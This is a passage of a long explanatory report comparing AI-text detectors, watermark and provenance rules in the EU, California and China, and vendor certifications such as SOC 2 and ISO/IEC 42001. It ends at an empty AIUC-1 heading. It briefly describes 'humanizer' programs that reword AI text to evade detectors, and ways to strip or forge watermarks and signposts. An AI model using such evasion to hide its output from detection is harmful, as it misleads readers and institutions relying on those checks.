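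Humanizers are programs that reword AI text to get past detectors, and a detector that works against one may fail against another. After Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half the passages or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the long ones. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that both detectors missed at least 96% of AI-rewritten abstracts after humanizing.

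### Non-native writers

Early detectors often misclassified second-language writing as AI-generated. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts.

The same detectors were almost perfectly accurate on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), which includes the study, links the difference to perplexity, since the TOEFL essays that every detector flagged were especially predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

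The leading commercial products have since improved. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Among people who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8%, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers, who had free access to GPTZero, found no higher rate for international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

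These applicants wrote essays of 250 to 500 words and were probably fluent, so the result may not hold for beginners or for short answers. After the 2023 study, Turnitin reported that its detector treated non-native writers differently only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Park and colleagues' results also suggest that a teacher who picks a free online detector may still get one as bad as the tools of 2023.

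### What a flag means

As with watermarks, a flag is less reliable when AI text is rarer. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 100 essays are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 10 are AI-written, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 10, so about 48% are right.

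A lower false positive rate makes flags much more reliable. At the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, about 98% of flags would be right even if only 10 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written. A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each essay submitted. If the rate is 1% and mistakes are independent, an honest student who submits 30 essays has a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

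Suppose the university also checks essays with a second vendor's equally accurate detector. The table shows the chance that an essay is AI-written for each combination of verdicts, assuming the two detectors' mistakes are independent.

| Verdicts | If 100 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written | If 10 are |
|---|---|---|
| First detector flags it, nobody asks the second | 91% | 48% |
| Both flag it | 99.9% | 99% |
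| First flags it, second doesn't | 50% | 8% |
| Neither flags it | 0.1% | 0.01% |

When the vendors disagree about an essay, the university therefore has at best an even chance of judging correctly whether AI wrote it. If it acts only when both flag an essay, it makes almost no false accusations, but it catches 81% of AI-written essays instead of 90%.

Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, so a second opinion is worth less than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, each on a single model. Of the human abstracts they tested, 12% were flagged by at least one detector, compared with the 21% expected if the mistakes had been independent.

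Vendors disagree in practice. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), a study with two co-authors from Pangram, compared Pangram's and GPTZero's verdicts on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram called human-written, but on only 392 of the 500 that Pangram called AI-written. Nobody knew for certain which articles were AI-written, so the comparison can't show which company was right. It also left out articles that Pangram considered mixed, where disagreement is probably more common.

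Disagreement between detectors makes ratings shopping possible. A student who used AI can try several detectors and show the teacher only a "human" result. A hostile reader can run an honest writer's work through several detectors and cite only an "AI" result. A university can prevent both by choosing its detector and cut-off before anyone submits an essay.

### Turnitin's contracts

Universities bought Turnitin to catch plagiarism long before ChatGPT. Carrillo (2026) reports in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* that Turnitin reaches more than 71 million students worldwide and 98% of UK universities. Students often submit their work through Turnitin inside the university's course software, and teachers read its reports there.

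Turnitin added AI detection to this service in April 2023. Vanderbilt University later complained that it had received less than a day's notice and could not turn the feature off at first. Turnitin already had a contract, a review of how it handled student data and a connection to the course software, all of which a competitor would have needed to get, so its detector could become the default without having to prove more accurate than others.

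Turnitin's own figures are the main evidence on its accuracy. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* cites a Turnitin paper that puts the false positive rate at 0.51% for academic writing, and compares it with the 0.004% Pangram measured for its own detector. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* reported that Turnitin had acknowledged a 4% false positive rate for single sentences and declined to make its service available for testing.

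Some universities have turned AI detection off because they doubt its accuracy. Vanderbilt did so in August 2023, after estimating that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly labelled papers in a year. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects statements from other universities. Yale has disabled Turnitin's AI feature, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer a detector across the university.

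Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026. It had checked almost 150,000 assignments in one term and estimated that nearly 1,500 were falsely flagged, again assuming a false-positive rate of 1%. A third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. *Why universities are turning off the 'AI polygraph'* (Davison, 2026) describes similar decisions in South Africa.

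More recent departures are about student data. In July 2026 Turnitin announced new terms that would have let it use student work to develop AI tools, then postponed them until at least September 2027. According to its *Turnitin* notice, the University of Southampton will still leave after the 2026–27 academic year because the company intends to return to the plan. Newcastle and Westminster are leaving too (Luckhurst, *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, 2026), and by November University College London was reconsidering its use (Times Higher Education, *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns*, 2026).

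Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reported that Turnitin denied the accusations about its use of student work. In the United States, Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) notice told staff that the university had let its AI-detection contract lapse on legal advice because the terms had changed. Universities got the detector through a single contract, and problems with that contract can lead them to drop it, however accurate it is.

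### Conferences, journals and newsrooms

Publishers had no equivalent default, and several have chosen Pangram. *PNAS Nexus*, a sister journal of *PNAS*, lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, gives the most detailed account of such a choice. It told authors in its position paper track to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes.

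Before relying on Pangram, the organisers tested it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none got an AI score of 50% or more. Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, and the score is the percentage of windows that it flags, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that AI wrote every word. The organisers also found that scores depended heavily on window length. With the normal windows, 42.7% of the submissions scored 90% or more, compared with only 12.7% when the windows were about 100 words.

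NeurIPS used the smaller windows, which miss more AI text but make it less likely that a few AI sentences will get a whole page flagged. It rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, without review. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. The rest scored lower, and for those the organisers also relied on other evidence, such as an author's statement that no AI was involved. They asked for proof, such as earlier drafts, for another 123 papers.

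NeurIPS also tested whether Pangram would flag copy-editing that the conference's rules allowed. It had an AI model proofread or lightly edit ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none of them. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% of human-written abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. Ten passages are too few to settle the matter, and the amount of editing may have differed between the two tests. An author who used AI only to polish a paper has good reason to keep the drafts in case a detector flags it.

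Outsiders can also check anything that is already public. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) says that Pangram analysed peer reviews for another conference, ICLR, after a researcher suspected that AI had written reviews. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people credit the tool with helping to sink a lucrative book deal and exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. In these cases Pangram acts as a rater, judging writers who never agreed to it.

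If editors and critics use Pangram, writers want to know how it will classify their work before they publish, which creates a modest network effect. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that authors are already changing their writing because of the detector. A result from a less familiar detector would protect them less, even if that detector were more accurate.

### Checks on the vendors' claims

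Jabarian told the Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* podcast that detector companies advertise 99% success and that buyers can't verify this without a benchmark. Even if verified, the number would mean little, because a program that labels every essay "human" is 99% accurate when 1% of essays are AI-written.

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado's claim that its detector was over 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model could reliably classify only academic writing, although customers mostly submitted marketing text. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, it was right about 53% of the time.

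The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Workado may not make claims about a detector's accuracy without reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence, publish a description of it and tell eligible customers about the settlement. The order will normally last 20 years. It binds only Workado and sets no minimum accuracy, so a company could legally sell an inaccurate detector if it described the product honestly. But other vendors can take the order as a warning that they may have to produce the tests behind their advertising.

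Vendors don't need accreditation to sell a detector. The closest thing to a common test is RAID, a large public collection of human and AI texts, but much of its AI text comes from old models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID and 200 AI texts it generated with newer models. Neither detector made a mistake. A test this easy can identify a weak detector like Workado's, but it can't rank the best ones.

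Jabarian and Imas propose routine public audits, which they compare to stress tests for banks. The auditors would need new texts each time, because vendors could train their detectors on anything already published. The auditors would also have to record which version of each detector they tested. GPTZero complains that academic papers often omit the version and present old results as if they were current.

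### Whether a common test would produce one winner

Pangram would be the favourite. It led in most of the comparisons above and came first of seven detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), scoring 0.982 against 0.909 for GPTZero and 0.897 for Originality.ai. Retraining for every new model is a fixed cost, which also favours a company with many customers.

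The best detector depends on the buyer. Jabarian and Imas measured error rates on text from Gemini 2.0 Flash at a cut-off of 0.5. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, Pangram makes about 3 mistakes and GPTZero about 8. If 500 are AI-written, Pangram makes about 14 and GPTZero about 11. All of Pangram's mistakes are AI-written texts it fails to flag, so a university worried about false accusations would choose it in both cases. A website that only wants to hide spam might prefer GPTZero in the second case.

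Buyers also gain little from choosing the same detector as everyone else. Two universities can use different detectors without inconvenience, whereas a picture's signed history is useful only if the next website can read it. And if a general-purpose model can match a specialized detector at a fraction of the price, new competitors can enter easily.

A common test would therefore be more likely to drive out bad detectors than to leave only one. It would have the most effect on universities if Turnitin had to take part. Universities could require that when they renew their contracts, which many are already reviewing because of the current dispute over student data.

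## How the EU, California and China decide which marks count

Schools and publishers can choose any detector, but companies that run AI generators now have less freedom in how they mark their output. The EU, California and China all require marks. EU law lists the properties that marks must have and lets the company choose the technique. California's law refers to industry standards without naming one. China requires a single format, which it wrote itself. The three also differ on whether anyone has to show viewers what the mark says about a picture, which may matter as much as the format.

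### Four properties instead of a format

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that machines can detect it. Their methods must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art.

The four adjectives give engineers little detail to build from, so the European Commission appointed six independent experts to write a voluntary code that supplies it. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere contributed, according to the Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026.

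The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) explains four properties of marks. Marks are effective if people can get a detection result and understand it. They are reliable if the detector is accurate on unaltered content of different kinds and lengths, and robust if the detector still works after the content has been compressed, cropped, screenshotted, printed and scanned, or deliberately attacked. They are interoperable if people can detect AI content regardless of which company's technique marked it.

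No single technique currently has all four properties, so the Code calls for two layers on images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. The first is signed, time-stamped metadata, and the second is an invisible watermark. The Code's rule doesn't specify a metadata format, but Content Credentials are the obvious choice. Each layer makes up for weaknesses of the other, and they are assessed together under the Code, so neither has to pass every test alone.

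Free text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an e-mail, can't carry metadata. For such text a watermark is enough, and companies need to add one only to passages longer than 200 tokens. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

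Detectors that need no mark, such as Pangram's, are optional under the Code because its drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. The detectors' failures on text from some new models support this judgement. A company may also keep logs or fingerprints of its output, but only as an extra.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks by their own methods, with outside experts if they choose, and authorities may review the results. A text watermark that misses a fifth of 200-token passages, as OpenAI's did in the company's own tests, therefore doesn't automatically fail. The lack of a minimum leaves room for competing techniques but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a mark is good enough.

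A company can depart from the two layers if it proves to the authorities that its technique performs at least as well. This should keep the Code from locking in today's technology. For a small company, however, copying the recommended combination will usually be cheaper than proving that something else is equally good.

### Who may use the detectors

Companies that sign the Code must offer a free detector for every mark they use. They can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification that lets others build a detector. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the service is expensive to run.

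Even these small companies have to give regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups free, unlimited access. A broadcaster like DW could then check a whole day's agency pictures. As a signatory, Google would have to give newsrooms a way around the limit on bulk queries in its public portal.

The Code's rules are looser for watermarks in free text. Because these watermarks are less reliable, companies may limit the detector to verified experts until better methods exist. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore keep their text detectors from the public without breaking the Code.

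Users can also ask for a signed copy of a result, with a hash of the item, a time-stamp and the name of the detector. A photographer whose picture an editor has rejected could show which file the detector checked and when. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must recognise content that carries the old mark. A company that closes down without a replacement must hand its detector to the authorities.

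Companies may use marks and detectors from outside suppliers, but they remain legally responsible for the result. Suppliers can also sign the Code, and signatories include Trufo and KeeeX, which sell tools for authenticating content. Either way, the AI company must pay for the marking and usually offers the checks for free.

### Many watermarks behind one door

A reader who finds a suspicious picture rarely knows which company's detector to try. The Code therefore gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Bontcheva and colleagues list three ways to do this and allow any other method with comparable results.

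One route is a shared query standard. Each company keeps its own watermark and detector, but all the detectors accept the same kind of request and answer in the same format. Another is a signpost, a small public mark in the content that identifies the right detector without revealing the secret watermark. A third is a joint service, where a group of companies lets people check for all the companies' marks at once.

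The choice of route affects the number of false alarms. Suppose 20 companies each have their own image watermark, each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures, and the errors are independent. If DW sent each of its 140,000 daily pictures to all 20 detectors, it would make 2.8 million queries a day. An unmarked picture would have a 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, chance of being flagged by at least one detector, so DW would get roughly 2,800 false alarms a day. If all 20 companies shared one watermark, it would get about 140.

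Signposts could reduce the false alarms further, because software would query a detector only when a picture carried a signpost, and most genuine photographs would carry none. A forger could paste a signpost onto a real photograph, but the detector would then find no watermark. The greater danger is that someone could remove the signpost from an AI image, since a mark that anyone can read is easier to find and erase. Without the signpost, software would have to query all 20 detectors or miss the picture.

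All these routes reduce the pressure to settle on one watermark. If a common tool could reach every company's detector, a small image company would gain less by joining SynthID, because its own watermark would be nearly as useful. The tool would also replace many separate connections with a shared one, as in the earlier example, where 15 connections replaced 50.

Google's answer to the rule is its SynthID partnerships. But the Code requires a joint service to be open to any other signatory, including small companies, and to be able to work with other detection services. If Google relies on a joint service, it will probably have to give up some control over who can join.

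Signatories must make their detectors reachable by the deadline, but the Code doesn't oblige browsers or social networks to query them. It only encourages AI companies to get their detectors built into platforms, and encourages platforms that have signed to keep the metadata. A shared way to reach the detectors is of little use to someone scrolling through a feed if the app never uses it. Text will remain harder to check, since companies can still restrict text detectors to experts.

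### Why companies sign a voluntary code

The Code is voluntary, but companies that ignore it must still comply with Article 50. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both found the Code adequate in July 2026. Signatories can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU, and authorities will focus on whether they follow it.

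Companies that haven't signed the Code must persuade the authorities by other means that they comply. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may need to compare their measures with the Code's point by point, and may receive more requests for information. A company that operates across Europe could have to persuade more than one national authority.

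The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) stresses that signing the Code does not give companies a safe harbour and that national authorities can still investigate what signatories do. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers who fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and detection, and 219 had signed a separate section for organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest, so 56 had signed both. A company that seldom publishes such material has to do very little to comply with the second section, so the total number of signatories is a poor measure of how far marking has spread. The National Bank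 of Romania and many advertising agencies signed only the second section.

The more important signatories are those of the marking section, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. In November, the list did not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, ByteDance or DeepSeek. Companies that have not signed may still mark their content. Adobe backs Content Credentials, and Apple and ElevenLabs are SynthID partners.

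The Act originally required every system to comply by 2 August 2026. The EU then gave systems already on the market until 2 December, which helps explain why companies released so many text watermarks in the autumn. Mistral published its method on the day the extension ended. Nobody has to mark content that was public before August.

The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories have promised to adopt better interoperability standards as they emerge. So the EU could still end up with one watermark standard, but it has not tried to pick one while the techniques are changing every few months.

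### California's preference for what platforms can read

California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 and amended in 2025 and 2026, covers AI developers, social networks and cameras. A state assembly committee, in its analysis of *SB 1000* (2026), summarized the plan as labeling AI content "fake", labeling much real content "real", and displaying both labels online.

Developers' duties in California began on 2 August 2026, and the state rewrote them on 30 September in SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026). Any company whose generator is publicly accessible in California must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must give the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The law does not require a disclosure in text. The company must also offer a free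 checking tool or direct users to someone else's.

The original act applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, and also required their owners to offer a visible label. SB 1000 removed the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Senator Becker, the bill's author, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything without one is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the quickest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both points seem right, and they apply equally to the labels that platforms will add and to those inside the picture.

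From 1 January 2027, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, the 2025 amendment, requires platforms with more than 2 million monthly users to check what people post for origin data. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the law, this duty covers only data in a widely adopted format from an established standards body. If such data reliably indicates that AI made or substantially altered an item, or that a camera recorded it, the platform must tell users. Platforms must also let users inspect the data, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and may not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible, according to the legal-tracking site PolicyRisk.

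This wording strongly favours Content Credentials over SynthID, which belongs to a single company, so a platform could probably comply without checking for SynthID. Under the original act, a developer could have used a mark that platforms had no duty to read. Becker warned that this would create a "fragmented ecosystem", and SB 1000 now requires developers' marks to fit widely recognised industry standards too.

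A new format is harder to establish because platforms needn't read it until many companies use it, and companies have little reason to use it until platforms read it. As in Arthur's model, an early lead can become permanent, and here the state adds to the leader's advantage. The law allows formats that are interoperable with an existing standard, so a newcomer's best chance is probably to build on C2PA.

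But metadata alone may not be enough, because the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, and signed metadata is neither. Developers who can add a watermark therefore have good reason to do so, which would bring them close to the EU's two layers.

The last of California's rules to take effect applies to camera manufacturers. Any device they first produce for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028 must, by default, include a hidden disclosure in what it records. The definition of a device includes mobile phones, so the rule covers the iPhone. If Apple follows C2PA's format to comply, the rule could do more to spread Content Credentials than all the professional cameras that now support them.

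From January 2027, websites that let people download AI models also may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required disclosures, according to the California Legislature. But a user can still download a compliant generator and remove the part that adds the mark.

In California, a violation costs $5,000 and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million. This is far less than the EU's maximum fine for a large company. The attorney general and local government lawyers can sue, but no state body approves marks in advance.

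The committee's analysis also describes how someone could make a true event look fake by feeding a real photograph into an AI generator, getting back the same picture with an AI mark, and posting the marked copy. Neither California nor the EU can easily prevent this. SB 1000 exempts small edits such as cropping and brightness changes from marking, which may keep some real photographs from being marked by accident. An attacker could still look for an edit that triggers the mark but leaves the scene intact.

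The federal government may yet limit what California can do. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected that the law, which concerns discrimination by AI systems, forces companies to change what their models produce. That argument would be weaker against California's act, because a hidden mark doesn't change the visible content. An opponent could more plausibly argue that the act forces companies to speak, though courts often accept requirements to disclose plain facts.

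The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out. Companies have to comply with California's act unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

### China's single format

China's rules, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the labels in detail.

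In China, companies must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead the public, such as realistic images and cloned voices. The text must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised". On a picture, the characters' height must be at least 5% of the shortest side, which is 54 pixels on an image of 1,920 by 1,080. An audio clip may carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

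China also requires files to carry a hidden label in their metadata, under a field named "AIGC". It records whether the content is AI-made, which company produced it and a number for the item. The standard reserves space for security data but doesn't require a digital signature like C2PA's, so someone with ordinary editing software could change or delete the field. To prevent this, China relies mainly on a legal ban on tampering with labels. The government encourages watermarks but does not require them.

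China requires platforms to check a file's metadata and show users one of three notices. If the metadata identifies the file as AI-made, the notice states this as fact. If that field is missing but the person posting declares that AI was involved, the notice describes the content as possibly AI-made. If there is no field or declaration but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, the notice describes the content as suspected AI. China thus makes detection without marks a routine part of labelling, while the EU treats it as optional. The weaker wording allows for some error, but it doesn't help a photographer much if a platform wrongly labels a real picture "suspected".

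China's approach has a clear advantage in speed because the government did not have to wait for companies to agree. Platforms such as WeChat and Douyin introduced labels when the rules took effect. The government wrote the standard and decides who must follow it, while AI companies and platforms bear the cost. The drawback is that a company with a more secure format still has to add the official one. Detailed rules can also become outdated quickly. California had to rewrite developers' duties less than two months after they took effect. By then, according to Becker, the law no longer described the leading technologies accurately.

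### One picture in three places

Suppose an advertising agency uses AI to make a realistic picture of a well-known beach and wants to publish it in Paris, Los Angeles and Shanghai. The table compares the main rules that would apply.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata in the picture | Signed, in an established format | In or compatible with a recognised industry standard | The official "AIGC" field |
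| Invisible watermark | Required | Not named, but the mark must be very hard to remove | Encouraged |
| Visible label | The publisher must disclose a deepfake | None required from the developer | Required if the picture could mislead |
| Free text | Watermark above 200 tokens | Not covered | Visible label |
| Checking | Free detector from the developer | Free tool, and large platforms check from 2027 | Platforms check |

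A single file can meet all three sets of technical rules when it leaves the generator. The software would add a watermark and a visible label in Chinese, write the "AIGC" field, and then sign everything with a Content Credential that includes the details California requires. Writing the field after signing would break the credential. The agency would also need a label that European readers understand. The Code offers an optional EU icon, but it can't replace the Chinese words.

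The agency could instead publish two versions, since few people in Paris want a Chinese label on a beach image. China lets the company behind a generator omit the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

When someone uploads the file to a Chinese platform, the platform has to add its own name or code and an item number to the metadata. This change will make the file's credential fail its check unless the platform supports C2PA and signs the new version. If someone then copies the picture to a Californian social network, the network may find an invalid credential even though the only change to the file was one that Chinese law required.

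Information can also be lost when images move into China. An image from ChatGPT may carry both a Content Credential and SynthID, but a Chinese platform must look for the "AIGC" field. If that field is missing and the user doesn't declare that the image is AI-generated, the platform may label it only as suspected AI, even though the file contains signed proof of its origin.

It is less clear what a Californian platform must do with a Chinese picture that has only the "AIGC" field. China's standard comes from an established body and companies across China use it, so it arguably counts as widely adopted. But platforms are only required to act on data that reliably indicates where content came from, and the field may not qualify because anyone can type it into a file.

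The rules for text are simpler because California's don't cover it. A long chatbot answer could carry a watermark for the EU and a visible notice for China, but neither would replace the other. If a user deletes the notice and pastes the answer into an e-mail, only the watermark is left, and the recipient probably can't use the detector.

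## Certificates that business buyers and insurers ask for

Business customers have had more influence than governments over which certificates AI vendors hold, although governments now set most of the rules for marking AI-generated content. Purchasing departments made SOC 2, a US audit of data security, almost unavoidable for software companies, though no law required it. Several of the largest AI companies have since added ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, involves testing an AI agent and can lead to insurance.

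### How buyers made SOC 2 unavoidable

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) audits, which accounting firms carry out. The auditor examines the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. A Type I report covers the design of these controls on a given date, while a Type II report covers how well they worked over a period, usually of three to twelve months. The customer gets a report rather than a certificate, with the auditor's opinion and, for Type II, the results of each test, including any the company failed.

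SOC reports date from 2011 and were once a niche service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. They spread because large customers send their suppliers long security questionnaires, which are tedious to answer. The Danish firms interviewed for *No Silver Bullet* (2025) complained of repeatedly answering similar but not identical questions, and preferred certification. If a vendor has 200 customers and each questionnaire takes ten hours, answering them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one employee. One report that all 200 customers accept would save nearly all of that time, and it becomes more worthwhile with each further customer that accepts it.

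Certificates also save customers work. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), a study of how universities buy educational technology, quotes a buyer whose security team lacked the staff "to check every single statement" that vendors made. Some vendors didn't answer the universities' questionnaire at all. An outside auditor's report gave the universities more reliable information, but software that a department adopted on its own might not be checked at all.

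According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, enterprise buyers began to require independent evidence of security when choosing vendors, and a voluntary framework became effectively mandatory. Reviewing this evidence is now a routine step before a contract. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) sets out a procedure for buying online software in which reviewers examine SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, then rate the vendor's security risk, and only then does the company sign.

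Buyers settled on one written standard, SOC 2, but many accounting firms can issue the report. The vendor chooses and pays the firm.

### Fast audits and the Delve allegations

A vendor has little reason to pay for a thorough report if its customer checks only that one exists. Software companies sell tools that speed up the work by gathering evidence for auditors. These tools are useful, but Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that making audits "fast and easy" may reduce their quality and objectivity. Accountants complained that the tools' marketing pressured firms to cut corners.

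Linton's firm competes with the cheap ones, so he has an interest in saying this. But the AICPA also sees a problem. Carl Mayes, its vice president for ethics and firm quality, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms were "leaning too heavily" on the platforms and not using enough of their own judgment. The AICPA's peer-review staff have been watching firms that do SOC 2 work, including those that issue many reports.

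In March 2026 these worries centred on Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. In an anonymous post, *Delve*, DeepDelver describes an e-mail sent to a few hundred of Delve's clients, including DeepDelver's employer. The sender claimed that Delve had exposed the clients' audit reports in a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent.

The most serious allegation, as IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises it, is that audit conclusions were produced before the observation periods had ended. If so, a Type II report would be worthless, because the auditor has to examine what happens during the period. DeepDelver also alleged that reports described controls as effective when evidence was missing, for instance on tests of how a company would respond to an attack.

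Delve denies the claims. According to The American Bazaar, it told reporters that it is an automation platform and doesn't issue compliance reports, and that clients can choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent firms. It described the allegedly fake evidence as templates. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it, but that doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

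Delve is right that the auditor is formally responsible for the opinion, but that doesn't show who wrote the conclusions or when. The auditors' working papers might, but customers don't normally see them. A customer can at least check that the auditor signed the report after the period it covers had ended and that the tests fit the vendor's business.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, published the requirements for such systems in December 2023. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

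Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the system, then examine how it works in practice. A certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

Suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applications. The auditor might pick a recent update to the tool and ask for the risk assessment, the manager's approval and the monitoring records. If the company's own rules require a bias test every three months, the auditor checks that staff ran the tests and acted on the results. But the auditor doesn't feed applications into the tool to see whom it rejects. So two companies can hold the same certificate even if one's tool makes twice as many mistakes as the other's. As CEPA points out, the certificates that OpenAI and Anthropic hold don't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate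 or that nobody can misuse Claude.

Private certifiers carry out the audits, and the company seeking the certificate pays them. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in 2025 and sets requirements for the certifiers. In January 2026, two years after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI), the first certifier to pass under its scheme for that standard. Companies could get certificates in the meantime, so a buyer who cares about accreditation needs to check whether the certifier was accredited when it issued the certificate.

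The holders include Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic. They are hard to count because many private firms issue the certificates. The number of holders would also be a poor measure of how much AI the certificates cover, since those held by AWS, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. A buyer has to check that the certificate covers the product it wants.

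CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark", while Papakonstantinou and colleagues give it the lowest score for its value as a market signal. They may have different audiences in mind, because corporate purchasing departments know the certificate but most consumers have never heard of it. Even a purchasing department can't use it to choose between Microsoft and Google if both have one, because it is a pass without a grade. It matters more to a small vendor, because a buyer that doesn't know the company may wonder why it has no certificate.

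### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

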